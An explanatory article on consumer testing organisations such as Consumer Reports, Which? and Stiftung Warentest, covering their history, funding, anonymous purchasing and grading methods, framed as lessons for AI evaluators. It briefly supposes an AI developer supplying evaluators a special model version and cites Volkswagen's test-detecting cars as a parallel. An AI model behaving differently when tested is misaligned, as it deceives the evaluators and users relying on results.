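# Subscriber-funded consumer testing organisations and what AI evaluators can learn from them

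## What are subscriber-funded consumer testers?

Subscriber-funded consumer testers are organisations that test goods and services for the people who buy them, publish the results with the makers named, and earn much of their income by selling those results to readers. Three of the best known are Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in the United Kingdom and Stiftung Warentest in Germany. Evaluators of AI models must now choose whether to buy the product like any other customer or take what the maker supplies, a choice these organisations settled decades ago.

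Their main tool is the comparative test, in which they test competing products by the same methods and publish the results for each named product. Staff first write a test programme that lists the properties to measure, the methods and the weight of each property. Each product usually gets an overall grade. Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), describes five such grades, from "very good" down to "unsatisfactory". When the laboratory has checked only some aspects of a product, Stiftung Warentest grades those aspects and gives no overall grade. Trained testers assess services by using them under cover and recording what happens.

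Testers go to this effort because a buyer in a shop can see a product's price, size and colour, but little else that matters. To learn how a beard trimmer ages, Stiftung Warentest had a machine run it through horsehair for the equivalent of seven years, then had experts compare its cut, noise and heat with those of the new device. In a test of battery lawnmowers the same year, some models cut more than three times as much grass on one charge as others. A test of mobile hotspots found a security hole almost ten years old. A buyer would discover the mower's weakness in the first summer and the trimmer's after some years, but might never discover the security hole.

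Advertising does not close this gap. The seller often knows the answer but has a reason to share only the flattering part, and the maker of a poor mower can promise a long battery life as easily as the maker of a good one. JCPL's *Consumer Reports*, a public library's note on the American organisation, links the organisation's founding in 1936 to a time when advertising first flooded the mass media and buyers had no reliable way to tell "hype from fact". The need arose somewhat earlier, since demand for tests was already strong in the 1920s.

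Who pays for a test matters because readers cannot easily check the test themselves. A manufacturer that pays a laboratory can choose the sample, withhold a bad result and take its next order to a more lenient laboratory. Such tests can still be competent, and they suit narrow questions such as whether a plug meets a safety standard. They are poorly suited to ranking rival products, because most of the paying companies would have to come out below first place. When readers pay, the tester loses nothing by giving a product a low mark, but it loses its business if readers stop trusting its marks. The weaknesses of reader funding are that subscribers can easily share results with people who have not paid, and that a tester that depends on subscriptions will favour subjects that sell them.

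### From *Your Money's Worth* to Stiftung Warentest

In 1927 Stuart Chase and F. J. Schlink published *Your Money's Worth*, a best-seller about what American buyers got for their money. Readers wanted to know which brands to buy. Schlink took over the product list of a small consumers' club in White Plains, New York, and built an organisation, Consumers' Research, around it. Consumers' Research accepted no money from manufacturers, dealers or advertising agencies. Its bulletin had 565 subscribers in 1927 and 42,000 five years later.

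Consumers Union, its successor, came out of a labour dispute. In August 1935 staff at Consumers' Research formed a union chapter, Schlink dismissed the chapter's president, and the staff went on strike. Schlink hired strikebreakers and armed guards, and refused arbitration by a panel under the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. In February 1936 Arthur Kallet, a leader of the strikers, and Colston Warne, a professor at Amherst College, founded Consumers Union. Its magazine appeared that May. Radford (2026) recalls in *Keeping Our Promise to You* that the first issue covered stockings, cleaning products and the difference between Grade A and Grade B milk. By 1940 Consumers Union had 71,000 readers and had overtaken Consumers' Research, which stopped testing in the early 1980s after a change of owner.

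The House Un-American Activities Committee, which Congress created in 1938 to look for disloyal groups, put Consumers Union on a list of "subversive" organisations. Its links with labour leaders counted against it, as did its refusal of advertising, which critics saw as a plot against free enterprise. The committee later removed it from the list, and Consumers Union seems to have gained more sympathy than it lost from the affair.

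In Britain the idea began in the Labour Party, whose research director, Michael Young, wanted a "Consumer Advisory Service" in the party's 1950 manifesto. Harold Wilson turned the proposal down, but Young kept pursuing the idea, with encouragement from Dorothy Goodman, an American, and her British husband Raymond. The first issue of *Which?* came out in October 1957 from a converted garage in Bethnal Green, in east London. Its 32 pages covered electric kettles, sunglasses and aspirin, among other things. Two years later *Which?* had 150,000 members.

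West Germany's federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964, and the foundation's magazine followed in 1966. The state funded the foundation at first and paying readers came later, whereas readers had paid for the American and British organisations almost from the start.

### The three organisations in 2026

Subscriber funding is a matter of degree. Consumer Reports collects donations as well as subscriptions, and Which? earns about a quarter of its trading income from sources other than subscriptions. Stiftung Warentest received a yearly federal grant until 2023 and now draws on an endowment that the state built up to replace the grant.

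Consumer Reports, formerly Consumers Union, is a tax-exempt nonprofit corporation in Yonkers, New York. It has more than 550 employees, and Phil Radford has been its president since 2025. In its 2025 financial year it tested over 2,300 products and services in more than 100 categories, from car seats to bicycle helmets, according to its own annual review. It also ran more than 80 national surveys.

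The exact number of its paying readers is uncertain. Consumer Reports' *Financials* lists 4,590,452 members on 31 May 2025, about 5% fewer than a year earlier. The organisation publishes this count under New York's law on nonprofit corporations. Its publicity gives a figure of 5 million members, and its page about working with state legislators gives 6 million (Consumer Reports, 2026). The legal count is the best figure available, although it covers members of the corporation and may not match the number of paying subscribers exactly.

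Which? is the trading name of two bodies, the Consumers' Association and Which? Limited. The Consumers' Association is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders and that its members promise to pay a small sum, up to 50 pence each, towards its debts. Any subscriber may become a member and vote. The association owns Which? Limited, a commercial company that publishes the magazines and passes its profits to the charity. A council of nine elected and up to six co-opted trustees governs both bodies. *Consumers' Association*, an open-data charity listing, gives a staff of 643 in June 2025, down from 685 two years earlier.

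Which? tested 3,390 products in the year to June 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers' Association* (2025). It added 17 new kinds of test, including tests of cinema projectors, slushy machines and nasal hair trimmers. It ended the year with 500,063 members, down 4.1%, the same percentage fall as the year before.

Stiftung Warentest is a charitable foundation in Berlin. The federal government, as founder, appoints the seven members of its supervisory board, which appoints the executive. Since 2024 the executive has been one person, Julia Bönisch. The foundation's statutes (*Satzung*, 2014) also provide for an 18-member advisory council, with six members from consumer groups and trade unions, six from business associations and six independent experts. The foundation must tell the council about each planned comparative test at least 18 days before a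 meeting, and the council may object.

Business members hold six of the council's 18 seats, but the voting rules limit their power to stop a test. If the council objects to a plan, the executive can bring it back to a later meeting. The test is then stopped only if three quarters of all members, 14 of the 18, object, and even then a unanimous supervisory board can let it go ahead. The six business members and all six independent experts together would still need two votes from the consumer side. With the supervisory board's consent, the executive may also withhold a plan from the council for a time if early notice would endanger the objectivity of the results. The seats give business early knowledge of plans and a voice in the discussion. The statutes bar the foundation from representing consumers politically, whereas its American and British counterparts campaign and lobby.

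The foundation examined 34,422 products in 2023, ten times as many as Which? in its latest year, but nearly three quarters of these were investments and pension products. Many such products appear in market overviews, which list features such as an interest rate without testing anything in depth. The foundation's 133 product tests and 72 service tests, each covering several competitors, are a more useful measure of its output. Independent laboratories carry out the tests to the foundation's specifications. For televisions, headphones, smartphones and similar goods, it often takes part in a joint test, which consumer organisations from several countries plan and pay for together so that each can afford to cover more models.

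Stiftung Warentest reports a paid circulation of 285,000 for its main magazine and 185,000 for its financial magazine, and more than 140,000 paid subscriptions to its website. Adding these up would overstate the number of paying readers, since one person may pay for more than one product.

### Four rules

Consumer testers protect their results by buying products anonymously, taking no advertising, limiting how manufacturers may use their ratings, and publishing their methods.

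In an anonymous purchase, the tester buys a product at the ordinary price through ordinary channels, without the seller knowing that it will go to a laboratory. A supplied sample is one that the manufacturer chooses and gives or lends to the tester. Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest both say that they buy in shops as their readers do. Which? says that it accepts no "freebies" from manufacturers or retailers. This is a slightly different promise, because a tester can pay for a product and still let the seller know who is buying.

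Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy* bars companies from using its ratings to promote a product without its express written permission. Which? sells this kind of permission, called a rating licence, to companies whose products have earned one of its endorsements.

Publishing the methods constrains the tester more than the manufacturer. A company that dislikes its grade can repeat the measurement, and a reader who cares more about noise than speed can see how much each counted towards the grade.

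### Why testers refuse advertising

Advertising can bias a product tester even if no advertiser offers a bribe or makes a threat. If a magazine earns a tenth of its income from washing machine makers, every editor knows which companies could cancel. The editors may then soften a harsh verdict, postpone a test to next year, or drop a whole product group. Readers see none of this, because they have no way to know about a test that never took place. Since readers pay for a judgement they cannot check, even an unfounded suspicion of bias makes that judgement worth less to them.

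This is why the rule sometimes covers more than advertisements. Consumer Reports once declined to renew a car dealership's bulk subscription because of "the appearance of an impropriety". The money was for subscriptions, but it came from a business with an interest in the ratings.

Testers that refuse advertising and rely on subscriptions have to keep much of their work behind a paywall, whereas advertising could pay for ratings that everyone could read for free. The people who most need to avoid a bad purchase may be the least willing to pay for advice before they buy.

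Some sources of income closely resemble advertising. The most common is the affiliate link, where a shop pays the tester a commission when a reader clicks through from a rating and buys something. Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners* lists Amazon, Best Buy, Home Depot and Walmart among the retailers, and says that none of them can influence or pay for the placement, reviews or ratings of products. Consumer Reports has a similar arrangement for cars. It collects a fee from TrueCar, a network of more than 15,000 dealerships, when a member buys a car from one of the network's dealers. Consumer Reports has no financial relationship with the dealers themselves.

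These commissions differ from advertising income. A large shop sells most of the competing brands, so the tester may earn a commission whichever of them comes first, and no manufacturer can punish a bad grade by withdrawing its money. But the commission depends on a purchase, so the tester earns nothing when it advises readers to keep the old machine another five years, or when it recommends a good product that no partner shop stocks. The tester's income is also less separate from the companies it grades when the shop has its own brand in the test, as Amazon and Walmart can. Consumer Reports' assurance covers direct influence, where a retailer asks for a better rating, but not the more gradual influence of commissions on which products a tester chooses to cover.

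The arrangement also doesn't fit one of the organisation's descriptions of itself. Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* describes it as "Funded entirely by members and donors, not advertisers or corporations", but commissions from retailers and fees from TrueCar are payments from corporations, even if all of the money goes to the nonprofit's work.

Which? has gone further in this direction. It reports strong growth in retail affiliate income, switching-service fees and partnerships with financial companies. It also sends out a deals newsletter and has arranged member offers on renewable energy products from a company called Heatable, while advising the same members on how to heat their homes. It has adopted principles requiring such partnerships to put consumers first and be independent and transparent. Still, an offer from one named company looks more like an advertisement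 than a link to a shop that sells every brand does.

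## Why do testers buy products in shops instead of accepting samples?

Even a tester that refuses advertising can lose control of its results if manufacturers choose the units it tests, so consumer testers buy their own. At Stiftung Warentest, manufacturers still learn a good deal about a test before it is published, which can seem at first to defeat the point of buying anonymously.

### One test from start to finish

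A test at Stiftung Warentest begins with a list of ideas. Staff read suggestions from readers, add their own, look at market research and compare plans with other testing organisations. After the advisory council discusses a plan, staff survey the market to find out who sells what and at what price. Some of this information comes from manufacturers, importers and dealers, according to a guide by the Federation of German Industries for the industry experts who advise the foundation (BDI, 2009). Some of the guide's details may have changed since, but its order of steps broadly matches the one in Stiftung Warentest's annual report for 2023.

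Next, staff narrow the market to products that a buyer might reasonably compare. In BDI's example, a test of washing machines covers only front-loading automatic machines that spin at about 1,400 revolutions per minute. Staff choose models within that segment by market share, price, technical features and availability across the country. They also try to learn which models are the same machine sold under different brand names, and then they buy the chosen models in shops.

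Staff draft the test programme before a laboratory measures anything. At least two weeks before a meeting, they send the draft to an expert advisory board, which is separate from the 18-member advisory council and which the foundation usually assembles anew for each project. The experts are unpaid, and the board should include nominees of consumer groups, suppliers and neutral specialists. They discuss which segment to test, which properties matter to buyers, how to measure them and how much each should count, but not which brands and models to include. Staff may also add a property because of a company's advertising, such as noise if a maker claims its machine is quiet.

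The foundation makes the final decision. If it disagrees with most of the experts or departs from the relevant technical standards on a serious point, it must explain why in written notes. It sends the programme and any notes to every supplier whose product is in the test.

An independent laboratory, which the foundation selects and pays, then carries out the tests. Staff evaluate its report and send each supplier the measured values for that supplier's product. Stiftung Warentest lists grading after this step, so the supplier of a washing machine learns how much water it used but not the grade for that water use. Staff then turn the values into grades, discuss how to present them, write the article and verify it before publication.

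Consumer Reports does much more of this work itself. Its *Research & Testing* lists 63 laboratories, more than 130 testing and research experts and a 327-acre car test centre. Staff shoppers or anonymous "secret shoppers" buy the products at full retail price. They buy some goods, such as house paint and food, in several parts of the country because these can vary with climate or region.

Testers must also buy any car they rate. News4JAX's *How Consumer Reports testing actually works*, a local television report from the laboratories, mentions that employees can later buy the cars at internal auctions.

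When an organisation tests products in its own laboratory, fewer outsiders know a test is under way. But it has to invest in expensive equipment, such as the echo-free room for testing loudspeakers that cost Consumer Reports more than two million dollars. Stiftung Warentest hires outside laboratories, so it can choose one that suits each product, but it has to trust the laboratory's staff to keep the test secret and treat all brands alike.

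### What a free sample would change

A manufacturer can improve a test result without building a better product by sending testers a better unit than most customers get. Suppose the amount of grass a manufacturer's lawnmowers cut on one charge follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 5% of the average. If the manufacturer measures 20 mowers and sends the best one, that mower will cut about 9% more than a typical one. The manufacturer can truthfully call it an ordinary production model, because nobody has modified it.

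A manufacturer can also tune a sample before sending it, by fitting a fresh battery, replacing a noisy bearing or changing the settings so that it runs faster than the units in shops. A laboratory that receives only one unit can't easily detect this, because it has nothing to compare it with. A unit bought in a shop may be better or worse than average, but the manufacturer did not choose or tune it for the test. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a special version of a model.

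Buying products anonymously does not protect testers against a product that detects when it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. These were ordinary production cars, so a tester could have bought one from any dealer, run the official test and got the same misleading result. To catch this, testers have to vary their methods or measure the product in normal use.

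Free samples can also make a tester grateful to the manufacturer, or dependent on it much as advertising would. A reviewer who relies on samples needs the manufacturer's goodwill for every future article, because the manufacturer can send its next model to somebody else. Sue Perry, an editor at Consumer Reports, told News4JAX that the organisation did not want readers to think that anyone but them was its first customer.

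The third advantage of buying is that testers can include any product on sale that they can afford, even if its manufacturer would rather keep it out. If testers rely on supplied samples, a company that expects a poor result can decline to take part, and readers will see a comparison in which the weakest products are missing.

Stiftung Warentest ordered 162 products, including jewellery and toys, from the online marketplaces Shein and Temu. *A lot of poison for little money* (Jungfer, 2025) reports that 110 of them, or 68%, failed to meet European Union standards. Jungfer was writing for Galaxus, an online retailer with an interest in such a finding, and added that a product can break the rules without being dangerous. Still, it seems unlikely that many of the sellers would have volunteered these items for inspection.

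### What it costs to buy everything

Consumer Reports said it expected to spend more than $30 million in a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or roughly $3,000 each on average. The amount varies widely and covers far more than the purchase price. The organisation reports testing only about 2,300 in its 2025 financial year, so the 10,000 probably includes many that it rated or reviewed without new laboratory work.

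Some products are too expensive for one organisation to buy and test alone. Readers of Stiftung Warentest had asked for a test of heat pumps, which are expensive and difficult to transport and install. The foundation tested six models in 2023, but could do so only jointly with European partners.

Testers recover part of what they spend on products by selling those left after testing. Consumer Reports holds several staff auctions a year, and Stiftung Warentest invites the public to bid online for products that have survived its tests (*Versteigerung*, 2026). Many products don't survive, because durability tests deliberately wear them out and chemical analysis uses them up.

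Buying in shops also delays results. A reviewer with a supplied sample can publish on the day a product goes on sale, whereas a tester that buys in shops cannot start until then. According to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2020*, the foundation tests televisions and cameras immediately after their launch. This shortens the delay, but the first buyers still have to decide without a result.

The delay matters most for products that are on sale only briefly. In April 2001 Stiftung Warentest introduced what it calls continuous testing, because innovative products often left the market too quickly for its usual schedule of tests and magazine issues. For these products the foundation keeps the same expert board for up to two years, leaves the test programme unchanged for as long as possible and tests new models as they come out. It now puts many of these results in its online databases soon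 after the laboratory finishes, without waiting for the magazine.

Companies sometimes raise the timing problem themselves. BDI's *Was Unternehmen bereits im Vorfeld der Beratung vergleichender Testvorhaben der Stiftung Warentest*, a leaflet on what companies can do before a test, lists the imminent launch of a new product generation as one reason for industry to raise concerns about a planned test. This concern can be reasonable, because a verdict on a model about to be replaced helps few readers. But a company whose current model is poor also has a reason to raise it. Objecting to the timing is therefore one way a manufacturer may regain a little of the influence that anonymous purchase takes away.

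The price of each unit also limits how many a tester can buy, and small samples make rare faults hard to find. If one unit in ten has a dangerous fault, a tester that buys two will miss the fault 81% of the time. It would need to buy 29 to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Small samples can also be unfair to the manufacturer, because a tester that buys only one unit has a one-in-ten chance of judging the whole model by a faulty one.

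In Stiftung Warentest's 2023 test of battery lawnmowers, one mower caught fire during an endurance test that simulated ten years of use, destroying the test rig and several other machines. The battery was charred, and nobody could establish the cause. The testers could not tell from one fire whether the whole model was dangerous or this unit had a defective battery. The foundation published the test on schedule, without grades for endurance.

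### Exceptions

ADAC, a German motoring club that also tests products, normally buys them anonymously too. When it can't, it takes a random sample from a larger stock to make sure the units match the quality of those on general sale. This prevents the manufacturer from picking the best unit, provided the stock is ordinary and the club chooses the units itself. But ADAC is then no longer anonymous, and whoever holds the stock can presumably still refuse access.

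Consumer Reports says its shoppers buy "all the products we test to generate our ratings" and that it accepts no samples for testing. That wording would still allow it to publish first impressions of a borrowed product, such as a car that dealers do not yet sell, as long as it does not base a rating on them. Readers may not always distinguish early impressions from tests, so the organisation needs to label the two clearly.

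The buyer's anonymity can also end when the appliance is set up for testing. Some manufacturers' instructions require their own service staff to do this, and BDI tells its experts to settle in advance how it should happen in the test laboratory. If the manufacturer sends a technician, that person will almost certainly recognise the laboratory. The foundation already owns the unit by then, but the technician might adjust it more carefully than for an ordinary customer.

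Buying a product in a shop doesn't show testers how the company treats its workers. Since 2004 Stiftung Warentest has added checks on working conditions and environmental protection to some of its product tests. For these it sends companies questionnaires and arranges factory inspections, so it needs their cooperation, which they can withhold. The foundation publishes refusals. In 2009, the lowest of its six ratings for corporate responsibility meant that a company had refused to give information and that none was otherwise available from it. When the foundation examined toy makers in 2023, some disclosed nothing useful. The foundation reports these ratings separately from its verdict on the product, so a company that withholds information can still get a good verdict on its toy.

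### Why tell the manufacturer at all?

Manufacturers know their products better than any laboratory does, and they can spot mistakes. A washing machine maker may see from the measured values that the laboratory ran the wrong programme, or that a result is so far from its own measurements that the unit must be faulty. The foundation should send the unit's serial number and production date with the values, where it has them, so that the maker can trace the machine. If the maker's objection looks sound, the foundation can repeat the measurement and correct the result before publishing it. BDI says this protects both sides from wrong verdicts, and DIN 66054, a German technical standard for product tests, requires it.

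Disclosure at this stage need not defeat the purpose of anonymity, which is to stop the manufacturer from influencing the unit tested. The laboratory already has the unit, so the manufacturer can dispute a measurement but cannot substitute a better machine.

It matters whether Stiftung Warentest buys a product before or after it sends the supplier the test programme. Its 2023 report lists the purchase first, while its current description of its work mentions the programme first. Neither states outright that staff buy every product before they notify its supplier. If the purchase comes first, the supplier can do little to change the product being tested. If the programme comes first, a manufacturer that wanted a better result would have to improve the products already in shops and warehouses. That would take months for washing machines, but a sausage maker could change the goods on the shelves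 within days or weeks. A maker of internet-connected products can act faster, even after the purchase, by sending a software update to the unit the tester has bought.

The foundation handles services differently, because a service provider can change its behaviour quickly. It generally sends in undercover customers first, then consults the expert board and sends the test programme to the companies. In 2023 it tested six large chains of opticians, and all of them did a barely adequate job of fitting frames. Opticians who knew that testers were coming could have spent more time with each customer that week.

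Some people in industry know about a product test long before the suppliers receive the programme. Under the 2009 rules, the foundation normally allowed at least four weeks for nominating experts and invited the chosen ones at least four weeks before their meeting, so parts of the industry had about eight weeks' notice of a test. The experts had to keep the plan secret, but they could consult specialists in their own industry if they bound them to secrecy too. The more people know about a plan, the harder it is to tell who leaked it. The rules also required experts to advise on behalf of their industry and not their employer, which is difficult for people who still work for that employer. Another BDI leaflet, *Wie berufene Industrieexperten zur Optimierung der Beratung in Fachbeiräten der Stiftung Warentest*, encourages experts to make suggestions about product selection and suitable independent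 laboratories. The foundation can't be sure that these suggestions are disinterested, though it is free to ignore them.

A test that stays the same for years gives manufacturers time to design for it. Consumer Reports sees this as partly a good thing, and says some companies use its standards in their own quality checks. Buyers gain if the test measures something they care about, such as how well a machine rinses out detergent, but much less if engineers improve only the wash cycle used in the test. Buying anonymously cannot prevent this, because every unit in the shops has the same design.

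When manufacturers check the measured values before publication, the resulting corrections are more likely to raise grades than to lower them. A manufacturer will look hard for an error in a low result but has little reason to report one in a high result. Its competitors would have a reason, but the foundation sends each company only the values for its own product and forbids companies to exchange them. To offset this bias, the tester has to recheck surprisingly good results at its own expense.

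## How do many measurements become one overall grade?

After a laboratory measures the properties in the test programme, the tester must decide how good each value is and how much each property matters. Measurement can't settle either question, so partners in a joint test can name different winners from the same measurements.

### From a measurement to a partial grade

Testers first turn each measurement into a partial grade, a mark for one property. Suppose a tester grades headphones on battery life, using a scale where lower is better. Headphones that play for 40 hours on one charge get 1.0, those that play for 10 hours get 5.0, and the grade changes evenly in between, so 25 hours gets 3.0. If the tester raises the threshold for a 5.0 from 10 hours to 20, the headphones that play for 25 hours get 4.0, although their battery life is the same.

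Stiftung Warentest made a choice of this kind in 2019. It graded the batteries of large Bluetooth headphones more strictly than those of in-ear models, because the large ones have bigger batteries. Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg's *Taugt das was oder kann das weg?* (2019) reprints the results table for schools, along with Stiftung Warentest's tables for hand cream and ketchup.

Many properties have no physical unit, so testers rely on people. Laughlin's *How we test headphones* describes how Which? has five expert listeners of different ages and ear sizes judge each pair on four audio tracks. Which? also takes measurements with an artificial ear. For the hand creams, Stiftung Warentest used an instrument to measure the water content of 20 people's skin before and after two weeks of use. An expert also looked for smears after people had applied the cream, waited three minutes, opened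 a bottle, poured a glass of water and used a tablet.

Stiftung Warentest's scale runs from 0.5 to 5.5, and a lower number is better, as in German schools. Grades up to 1.5 are "very good", 1.6 to 2.5 "good", 2.6 to 3.5 "satisfactory", 3.6 to 4.5 "sufficient" and 4.6 to 5.5 "unsatisfactory". Consumer Reports and Which? give scores out of 100, where higher is better.

### Adding up the partial grades

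To get an overall grade, the tester multiplies each partial grade by its weight and adds up the results. Here are two imaginary headphones on the German scale:

| Property | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Comfort | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Battery life | 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Durability | 10% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Pollutants | 10% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Weighted sum | 100% | 2.02 | 2.40 |

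Both models are "good" overall, and Model A wins, even though its grade for pollutants is "unsatisfactory".

Statisticians call such an overall grade a composite indicator. A weighted sum is compensatory, so a strength in one property can make up for a weakness in another, and the weights determine how much strength is needed. If sound counts for 40% and pollutants for 10%, a product that improves by one grade in sound can get worse by four grades in pollutants and keep the same overall grade. Few readers who saw "pollutants 10%" in a table would guess that the tester accepts this trade-off.

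A knockout rule is non-compensatory, meaning no strength elsewhere can make up for the bad result. If the overall grade can't be better than the grade for pollutants, Model A gets 4.8, "unsatisfactory", and Model B ranks higher.

The tester could instead give pollutants more weight. If it moves 20 percentage points of weight from sound to pollutants, Model A's sum rises to 2.70, "satisfactory", while Model B stays at 2.40 and takes first place. A shift of just over 11 points would reverse the order. But a heavier weight also helps products with very clean materials, because their pollutant score could then offset poor sound. A knockout rule penalises the bad result without giving other products this advantage.

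Some composite indicators use a method between these two. Since 2010 the United Nations has combined health, education and income in its Human Development Index with a geometric mean, which multiplies the components instead of adding them. A very low value pulls the result down further than it would in an ordinary average. To apply this method to Model A, we subtract each grade from 5.5 so that higher is better, take the weighted geometric mean and convert it back. Model A gets 2.31 and still wins narrowly. Magazine readers would probably find a weighted sum with a few written exceptions easier to check.

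### Knockout rules in published tests

In Stiftung Warentest's 2018 test of 17 hand creams, the weights were 40% for skin care, 20% each for how the skin felt and how easily the cream went on, and 10% each for packaging and for labelling and advertising claims. The test also had several knockout rules. Under one of them, if a cream's skin care was only "satisfactory", its overall grade couldn't be better than its grade for skin care. The weighted average of an Atrix cream's partial grades was 2.65, but it got a worse overall grade, 3.0, because that was its grade for skin care.

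Lilial, a fragrance for which the European Union's scientific committee could not name a safe concentration, had a weight of 0%, so leaving it out did not improve a cream's grade. But a cream that got only "sufficient" for Lilial lost half a grade. Florena's olive oil cream, which contained Lilial, got a published grade of 2.9 ("satisfactory"), although its other partial grades combine to about 2.3 ("good").

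Another rule lowered the grade of an expensive hand salve from Kiehl's, which had the best possible verbal grade for skin care. Its partial grades add up to 1.97, which would have been enough for second place. But the salve contained an allergen, limonene, that was missing from the list of ingredients, so it got only 4.0 for labelling and lost half a grade. It ended up with 2.5, tied for tenth place with one other cream.

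In the 2019 headphone test, the size of the deduction depended on how bad the result was. Sound counted for 55% of the grade and durability for only 5%, but a durability grade of "sufficient" or worse lowered the overall grade. A Skullcandy model costing about €48 got 1.8 for sound, better than the €170 winner. The weights alone would have given it an overall grade of about 2.3, "good", but its durability grade of 3.9 brought it down to 2.6, "satisfactory".

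Pollutants also had no weight in that test but could lower the overall grade. The laboratory found high levels of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons in the head cushion of a Bose model. Some chemicals in this group are carcinogenic, but the ones it found were not. The amount was close to the limit for Germany's voluntary GS safety mark. Stiftung Warentest graded the model "sufficient" for pollutants and lowered its overall grade. In the ketchup test, by contrast, the foundation gave pollutants a weight of 15%.

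The Swiss motoring club TCS uses a stricter method for tyres. In its winter tyre test, TCS (2022) explains that since 2012 it has graded any tyre below its top verdict by the tyre's worst partial grade, excluding comfort and noise, rather than by the weighted sum. This seems sensible for a product that lives depend on, because low wear doesn't help a driver whose tyres don't grip on a wet road. The disadvantage is that two tyres with the same worst grade get the same result, even if one is much better at everything else.

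### Best Buys, Don't Buys and the score for cars

In Which?'s current headphone test, sound counts for 50% of the score, battery life for 15%, noise cancelling, comfort and ease of use for 10% each, and durability for 5%. Price doesn't affect the score. Headphones that score at least 72% can become Best Buys, and those that score 45% or less are Don't Buys.

This formula lets high scores in some categories make up for a very low score in another. Headphones that scored 85% for everything except battery life, and zero for that, would total 72.25%, just enough for a Best Buy. A zero for durability could lower a product's total by no more than five points. Which? partly addresses this with a knockout rule. If its yearly member survey shows that a brand's headphones are unreliable, none of them can be a Best Buy, however well they do in the laboratory. The rule doesn't change the score, so a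 reader may find a product with 80% and no Best Buy label.

In October 2025 the Austrian consumer association VKI (2025) published a test that rated headphones from green to red on pollutants alone. The testers looked for 84 substances and found several different flame retardants in 72% of the samples, though the average amount was low. Which?'s published criteria for headphones do not include pollutants, so the same headphones could be a Best Buy in Britain and rated red in Austria without either laboratory making a mistake.

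Consumer Reports combines road-test performance, predicted reliability, owner satisfaction and safety into one overall score for each car, according to its *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars*. The road-test score alone draws on more than 50 tests. For safety, Consumer Reports adds or deducts points according to crash-test results and whether features such as automatic emergency braking are standard on every version of a model. It also deducts points if a car can steer and keep its distance by itself but has no effective system for checking that the driver is paying attention.

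These factors can outweigh the driving experience. *Which Brands Make the Best Cars?* (Bartlett, 2025) ranks 31 brands by the average overall score of their new cars. Mercedes-Benz averaged 81 in the road tests and Toyota averaged 77, but Mercedes-Benz had an overall score of 64 and Toyota had 75. Their reliability ratings were 2 and 4 respectively. Lincoln climbed 17 places in a year, partly because its ageing models had become more reliable.

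Consumer Reports does not give the weights for cars, so readers cannot check these scores as they can a hand cream's grade. An older, unofficial copy of Consumer Reports' *Rating Methods* says the exact formula is unpublished but gives most weight to reliability and safety-related tests. For appliances and electronics, it lists maximum weights of 20% for predicted reliability, 5% for owner satisfaction and 40% for data security and privacy. The weights vary by product, so security counts for more in a router than in a coffee maker. Models from brands with "poor" or "fair" reliability cannot be "Recommended". Some of these details may have changed since.

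### Counting the same fault twice

A weighted sum can give a property more influence than its stated weight if two partial grades partly measure the same thing. In Consumer Reports' car score, breakdowns probably lower both predicted reliability and owner satisfaction, because owners whose cars keep breaking down are less likely to say they would buy the same car again. But the overlap is far from complete. In Bartlett's table, Rivian has a reliability rating of only 2 and an owner satisfaction rating of 5, the highest of any brand.

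A tester can look for this problem by checking whether two partial grades rise and fall together across products. If they do, the tester can merge them or reduce their weights, but should first ask why they move together. Good manufacturers may do well at both, in which case each grade still measures something buyers care about.

Sometimes a tester counts a fault twice on purpose. The bad labelling grade for Kiehl's lowered the weighted sum and then triggered the half-grade deduction. Stiftung Warentest explains in its tables that such rules are meant to make a product's defects count more heavily.

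A property can also have less influence than its weight suggests. Skin care made up 40% of the grade for hand creams, but ten of the 17 creams got exactly 2.0 for it. The overall grades of those ten ranged from 2.1 to 2.9 entirely because of the other properties and the knockout rules.

### Small differences at a threshold

A fixed threshold can turn a tiny difference in a measurement into a large difference in the result. Rohn and Weihe (2013), in *Sind Rankings inhärent willkürlich?*, illustrate a rule from Stiftung Warentest's 2012 test of vacuum cleaners with an imaginary model. It gets 1.8 for suction, 2.0 for handling, 4.6 for environmental properties and 1.4 for durability. Weighted at 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, these grades average 2.2. But 4.6 is "unsatisfactory", and under the rule, an "unsatisfactory" for environmental properties made the overall grade one full grade worse, so the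 vacuum cleaner gets 3.2. If it had got 4.5 for environmental properties, that grade would have been "sufficient" and the overall grade would have stayed at 2.2.

Two laboratories, or two units of the same model, could easily differ by a tenth of a grade. Stiftung Warentest's sliding deductions for headphones reduce this problem, because a product just over the threshold loses less than one far beyond it, but readers find them harder to follow. In the smartphone test that Rohn and Weihe examined, Stiftung Warentest had not stated its deduction rules exactly enough for them to reproduce the results.

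The boundaries between verbal grades are thresholds too. In 2019, a ketchup from Alnatura got 1.6, "good". Its published partial grades add up to 1.535, which rounds to 1.5 and would have made it "very good". This is not necessarily a mistake, because the partial grades are rounded and the exact sum may have been slightly higher. But a difference of a few hundredths, which buyers would hardly notice in the ketchup, can change the verbal grade, which they would notice.

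Another German magazine, *Haus & Garten Test*, sets its grade boundaries 0.1 lower, so a 2.5 that is "good" at Stiftung Warentest would be "satisfactory" there. Which? has a similar problem at its boundary between 71% and 72%.

### How much do the weights change the ranking?

Rohn and Weihe, then computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, observed that testers almost always choose weights in multiples of five or ten. Nobody can show that suction should count for 20% and not 19% or 22%, so a ranking that depends on such a difference is partly arbitrary. For ten Stiftung Warentest tests from spring 2012, and for tests from other publishers, they used a computer to vary the weights at random a million times per test. No weight could fall by more than one percentage point or rise by more than two.

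Even these small changes reordered some products. In the smartphone test, ten of the 21 models changed position, four of them by three places. The Samsung Galaxy Note had shared first place with a Motorola model and now held it alone. One tyre moved up from second place to a shared first. No shampoo changed position, because 15 of the 16 had tied for first place.

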